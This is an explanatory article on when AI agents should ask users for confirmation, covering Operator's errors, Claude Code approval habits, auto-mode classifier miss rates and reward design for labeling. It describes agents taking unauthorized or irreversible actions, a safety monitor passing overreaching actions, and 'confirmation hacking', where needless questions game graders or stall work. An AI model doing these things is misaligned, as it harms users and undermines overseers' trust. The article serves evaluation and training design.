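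Some disagreements will remain, and keeping them is better than forcing a verdict. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) recommends that evaluators label each criterion separately, without needing consensus, and that the final record note any conflict between criteria. *AURA-Eval* instead dropped three samples because more than one label for the type of action was defensible. Dropping such samples suits a test better than a training set.

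Reinforcement learning still needs a single number, which the developer can calculate from the fields, for instance with a penalty of 1 for a broken rule and a further 5 for an unauthorized action that the user can't undo. The agent would then lose 1 point for run 1 and 6 points for each deletion in run 3. The developer has to use judgment to choose these weights, but can change them later without relabeling anything.

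## Whether more confirmation makes users safer

Penalizing an agent for skipping a confirmation makes sense only if asking would have helped. Asking helps when the agent is about to make a mistake and the user notices in time. If users read each question and can answer in a few seconds, a strict rule prevents harm with little disruption, and labels based on it train a useful habit. But if users approve requests without reading them, the same labels train the agent to interrupt people without protecting them.

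### Operator's mistakes and the 90% reduction

Operator made 13 errors when OpenAI ran it without safeguards on 100 everyday prompts in January 2025, and 5 of them were hard to undo or possibly severe. Besides the misdirected email and the wrong food order, OpenAI lists two cases where Operator mistakenly removed email labels in bulk and one where it set a medication reminder for the wrong date. With only 100 prompts, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 21%, and the rate of serious errors from about 2% to 11%.

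OpenAI reports that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. If that applied evenly, 13 errors per 100 tasks would fall to 1.3, and 5 serious ones to 0.5. But OpenAI doesn't say how it measured the reduction, or whether real users answered the confirmation requests.

A confirmation stops an error only if the agent asks and the user notices the problem. If *q* is the chance that the user notices, and errors are spread evenly over the actions that need confirmation, then:

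share of errors stopped = confirmation recall × *q*

Operator's recall was 92%, so a 90% reduction would require users to catch about 98% of the mistakes the agent showed them (*q* = 0.90 ÷ 0.92), including a wrong date on a reminder. It seems more likely that OpenAI counted most mistakes as prevented once the agent had asked for confirmation. If users caught only half of the mistakes they were shown, confirmations would stop 46% of the errors.

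OpenAI's workplace tests from September 2026 provide better evidence that a confirmation policy helps. OpenAI reports that the rate of unintended outcomes fell from 19.7% to 7.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 13.5% to 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Terra when the agents' instructions included the policy. Those reductions, 63% and 58%, are close to Sol's 57% and far above Astra's 12%. The tests were deliberately difficult, so the reductions may not carry over to ordinary use. OpenAI also doesn't report how carefully anyone checked the agents' questions, so it's unclear whether a hurried user would notice a wrong recipient or price.

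### How people answer when an agent asks

The best public data on how users answer confirmation requests comes from Claude Code, which until August 2026 asked by default before running commands or changing files. Users approved 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

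A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 97% of proposed actions are fine, a perfectly careful user will approve 97% of them. A test of whether users are checking has to include actions they should reject.

Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous approval requests, using 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

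The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why Claude Code would stop asking by default. Even so, if real users caught three times as many of the dangerous commands as these testers did, they would still miss more than half.

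People who have clicked past many harmless warnings tend to click past a serious one too. Security researchers call this habituation and have long studied it in browser warnings.

A rule that requires too many confirmations can lead some users to turn them off. In Anthropic's August data, 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions that can change or delete files) or used a mode that skips permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

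Users' approval habits also change with experience. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, as summarized by jc-aiwiki, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for new users. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users interrupt more often when something seems unusual.

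The increase looks like a change in how people supervise the agent, from approving each step to watching for trouble. But some of it may just reflect people choosing the settings they prefer, as Anthropic notes in the text reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Watching also works better for a long coding task than for a payment, which takes one click and may be over before anyone can interrupt.

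People do seem to read some requests. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions. Many of the rejected plans were probably harmless and just not what the user wanted, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people catch danger. But the difference suggests that people pay more attention when asked about the overall result than about a single step. In its guide to GPT-6, OpenAI suggests telling the model to do all the preparation first, so that the user approves "a concrete, reviewable result".

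A shopping question may also be easier to check than a shell command. A coffee drinker can easily spot the word "decaf", but even a programmer may need a minute to work out what a long command will delete. The 13.6% catch rate is therefore a reason for caution about purchase confirmations, but it doesn't measure how well they work.

### Automatic approval makes mistakes too

If people approve by habit, a developer can have a second model check the agent's actions. Anthropic gave auto mode, Claude Code's automatic approval, the same 1,053 dangerous commands. It blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so using both checks would have raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point over auto mode alone.

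Auto mode did much worse on a test of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests about running software systems, missing 81% of the risky actions, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. This appears to be AmPermBench, the benchmark described in SteerBench-Work. The table shows that result with Anthropic's own:

| What auto mode was tested on | Harmful actions passed | Harmless actions stopped |
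|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents | – | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% | – |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | – |
| 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester study | 11% | – |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, after improvements to auto mode | 7% | – |
| 128 ambiguous requests | 81% | – |

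The tests differ so much that auto mode has no single error rate. The 17% rate comes from about 9 misses in 52 cases, so the true rate for such actions could be from about 9% to 30%. In the 128-request test, many risky changes never reached the classifier, because auto mode lets Claude edit files inside the user's project without a check.

Anthropic found that in the 17% of real actions that auto mode wrongly passed, the classifier had usually identified the danger but was wrong about what the user had permitted. For example, a user might tell the agent to "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes). That doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the code's shared history, but the classifier could treat it as if it did. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who checks every action carefully.

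Wrongly stopping a harmless action usually causes little disruption here, because Claude can often finish the task another way without involving the user. Serdar and Mertayak's benchmark showed that other model reviewers can be far more cautious than auto mode.

Stopping fewer harmless actions tends to mean letting more overreaching ones through. Auto mode's quick first filter alone stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and passed 6.6% of real overreaching ones. When a slower check reconsidered the actions the filter had flagged, the two stages together stopped only 0.4% of harmless actions but passed 17% of overreaching ones. A developer who trains an agent to ask for confirmation faces the same tradeoff between missed and needless confirmations.

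Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own modes and may have used them for different work, so this doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference.

In a separate test of prompt injection, no attack succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. But even without permission checks, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so auto mode could prevent very few. The benefit was clearer for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, where Auto-review lowered the attack success rate from 19.0% to 5.8%.

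In August, Anthropic still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### When a question is worth asking

A simple calculation shows when asking the user is worth the interruption. Let *p* be the chance that the action is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, *q* the chance that the user catches the mistake, and *c* the cost of the interruption. Without a question, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. The question prevents a share *q* of that loss, so the agent should ask when:

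*q* × *p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose an agent is about to buy a $19 bag of coffee that the shop won't take back, with a 10% chance that it's the wrong one. In another task, it is about to permanently delete 12 drafts, with a 2% chance that the user still needs them. Rewriting them would take 20 hours, worth $600 at $30 an hour. Reading and answering a question takes the user one minute, so *c* is $0.50.

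| | Coffee purchase | Deletion of drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without a question (*p* × *L*) | $1.90 | $12.00 |
| Loss prevented by a careful user (*q* = 90%) | $1.71, so ask | $10.80, so ask |
| Loss prevented at the testers' average (*q* = 13.6%) | $0.26, so don't ask | $1.63, so ask |
| Loss prevented at the testers' rate after 50 requests (*q* = 5%) | $0.10, so don't ask | $0.60, so ask |
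| Lowest *q* at which asking breaks even | 26% | 4.2% |

Both questions are worth asking a careful user. If the user approves by habit, the deletion question is still worth asking, but the coffee question isn't worth the minute it takes. The dollar amounts are invented, but they show why a single rule for every purchase and deletion is hard to justify on these grounds.

An action can be unsafe even when the calculation comes out against asking. At *q* = 5%, the deletion question prevents only $0.60 of a $12 expected loss, leaving $11.40. Moving the drafts to the Trash would protect the user far better because the mistake would be easy to undo. A model that caught 89% of bad deletions would prevent $10.68 of the loss without taking any of the user's time, although auto mode's 89% comes from dangerous commands, not old drafts.

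The answer also changes as agents improve. If the chance of buying the wrong coffee fell from 10% to 2%, the expected loss would be $0.38, and confirming wouldn't be worth the minute even for a user who caught every mistake. For the deletion, the chance of a mistake could fall to 0.1% and a careful user would still gain slightly from confirming, since 0.9 × 0.001 × $600 = $0.54. Confirmation rules for irreversible, costly actions are therefore likely to stay useful for longer.

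The formula treats each question separately, but too many questions can make users less careful with the next one. Suppose a session includes ten deletions like this one, each with its own question. If users catch 17% of the mistakes, the ten questions prevent $20.40 in expected losses. If 50 needless questions come first and the catch rate falls to 5%, the ten questions prevent only $6.00. The needless questions then cost $25 in interruptions and $14.40 in lost protection, or about $0.79 each instead of $0.50 for the interruption alone. This assumes that the extra questions caused the drop in the tester study, which is plausible, though tiredness may also have contributed.

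The formula also leaves out some reasons for confirmation. Some people want to decide for themselves before any money leaves their account, even if the agent is nearly always right. A developer can respect that preference by requiring confirmation, without claiming that it prevents many mistakes.

### Why OpenAI treats needless questions as deception

In March 2026, OpenAI included "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" in its tests for deceptive behavior. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) calls the behavior "Confirmation Hacking", defines it as seeking needless confirmation or clarification "instead of completing the task", and counts it among misaligned actions.

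Neither source explains why this is deceptive, but it is probably because a question implies that the model needs an answer before it can properly continue. If it doesn't, the user gets a false impression of why the work has stopped. The word "hacking" also suggests a comparison with reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the developer wanted. For example, if graders penalize mistakes but not questions, a model can avoid penalties by asking whenever a task becomes difficult.

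"Deceptive" is too strong a word for a model that is unsure or is following a rule. If an agent asks before paying for the coffee because OpenAI's developer guide requires it to, it isn't hiding anything, even if this user finds the question pointless.

Williams and colleagues found low rates in ChatGPT, with 45.0 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 (about one in 2,200) and 17.6 for GPT-5.4 (about one in 5,700). But they excluded Codex and API traffic, so these figures don't show how often agents ask needlessly when they operate a computer.

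Rewarding only confirmation recall would encourage this behavior. Suppose the agent earns one point for each required confirmation and loses nothing for a needless one. Asking before every action can then never lower its score. To change this, the developer can subtract a penalty *k* for each needless question. If *r* is the chance that an action requires confirmation, asking earns on average:

*r* − *k* × (1 − *r*)

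The agent gains from asking only when this is positive, that is, when *r* is greater than *k* ÷ (1 + *k*). With no penalty, it should ask whenever the rule has any chance of applying. A penalty of 0.25 raises the threshold to 20%, and a penalty of 1 raises it to 50%. A developer can therefore weight a missed confirmation more heavily than a needless one while still penalizing needless questions.

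An agent with perfect recall may protect users less than one that misses some required confirmations. Suppose 20 of 100 actions require confirmation. One agent asks before 18 of them and before 12 others. If its users catch 17% of the mistakes they are asked about, they stop about 15% (0.90 × 17%) of the mistakes in the 20 actions. Another agent asks before all 100 actions. If its users catch an average of 11%, halfway between the testers' early and late rates, they stop 11% of the mistakes in the same 20 actions.

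### How to label an unnecessary confirmation

A labeler should judge a confirmation request by what the agent knew when it asked, not by whether the user approved. If users approve 97% of requests, a labeler who goes by their answers would mark nearly every request unnecessary. Training on those labels would teach the agent to stop asking, even in the few cases where a mistake would be serious.

The product rule may also require a question that the cost calculation doesn't justify, such as asking a user who approves everything to confirm the $19 coffee. The model shouldn't lose reward for obeying the rule, but the developer can note in a separate field that the question did little to protect the user.

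A vague question such as "Shall I continue?" deserves little credit. Even a careful user can't tell from it that the cart contains decaf, so *q* stays close to zero.

The penalty for a needless question can also depend on how much it disrupts the task. OpenAI notes that GPT-6 Astra tends to ask some questions while it keeps working. A needless question asked this way is less disruptive than one that stops a job overnight, although the user still has to read it.

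Emulated trajectories need particular care because the developer sets *q* by deciding how the simulated user answers. In the benchmark by Levy and colleagues, the simulated user approves every request, which makes *q* zero. Asking would never prevent a mistake in that setting, so an agent trained there only on outcomes would have no reason to ask. If the simulated user instead catches every error, the agent can propose the wrong coffee and rely on the user to notice.

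A better simulated user would sometimes miss mistakes, and would miss more of them after answering many questions. The developer should also label the agent's proposal before the simulated user replies. An agent that proposes decaf when the user asked for dark roast has made a mistake, even if the user catches it.
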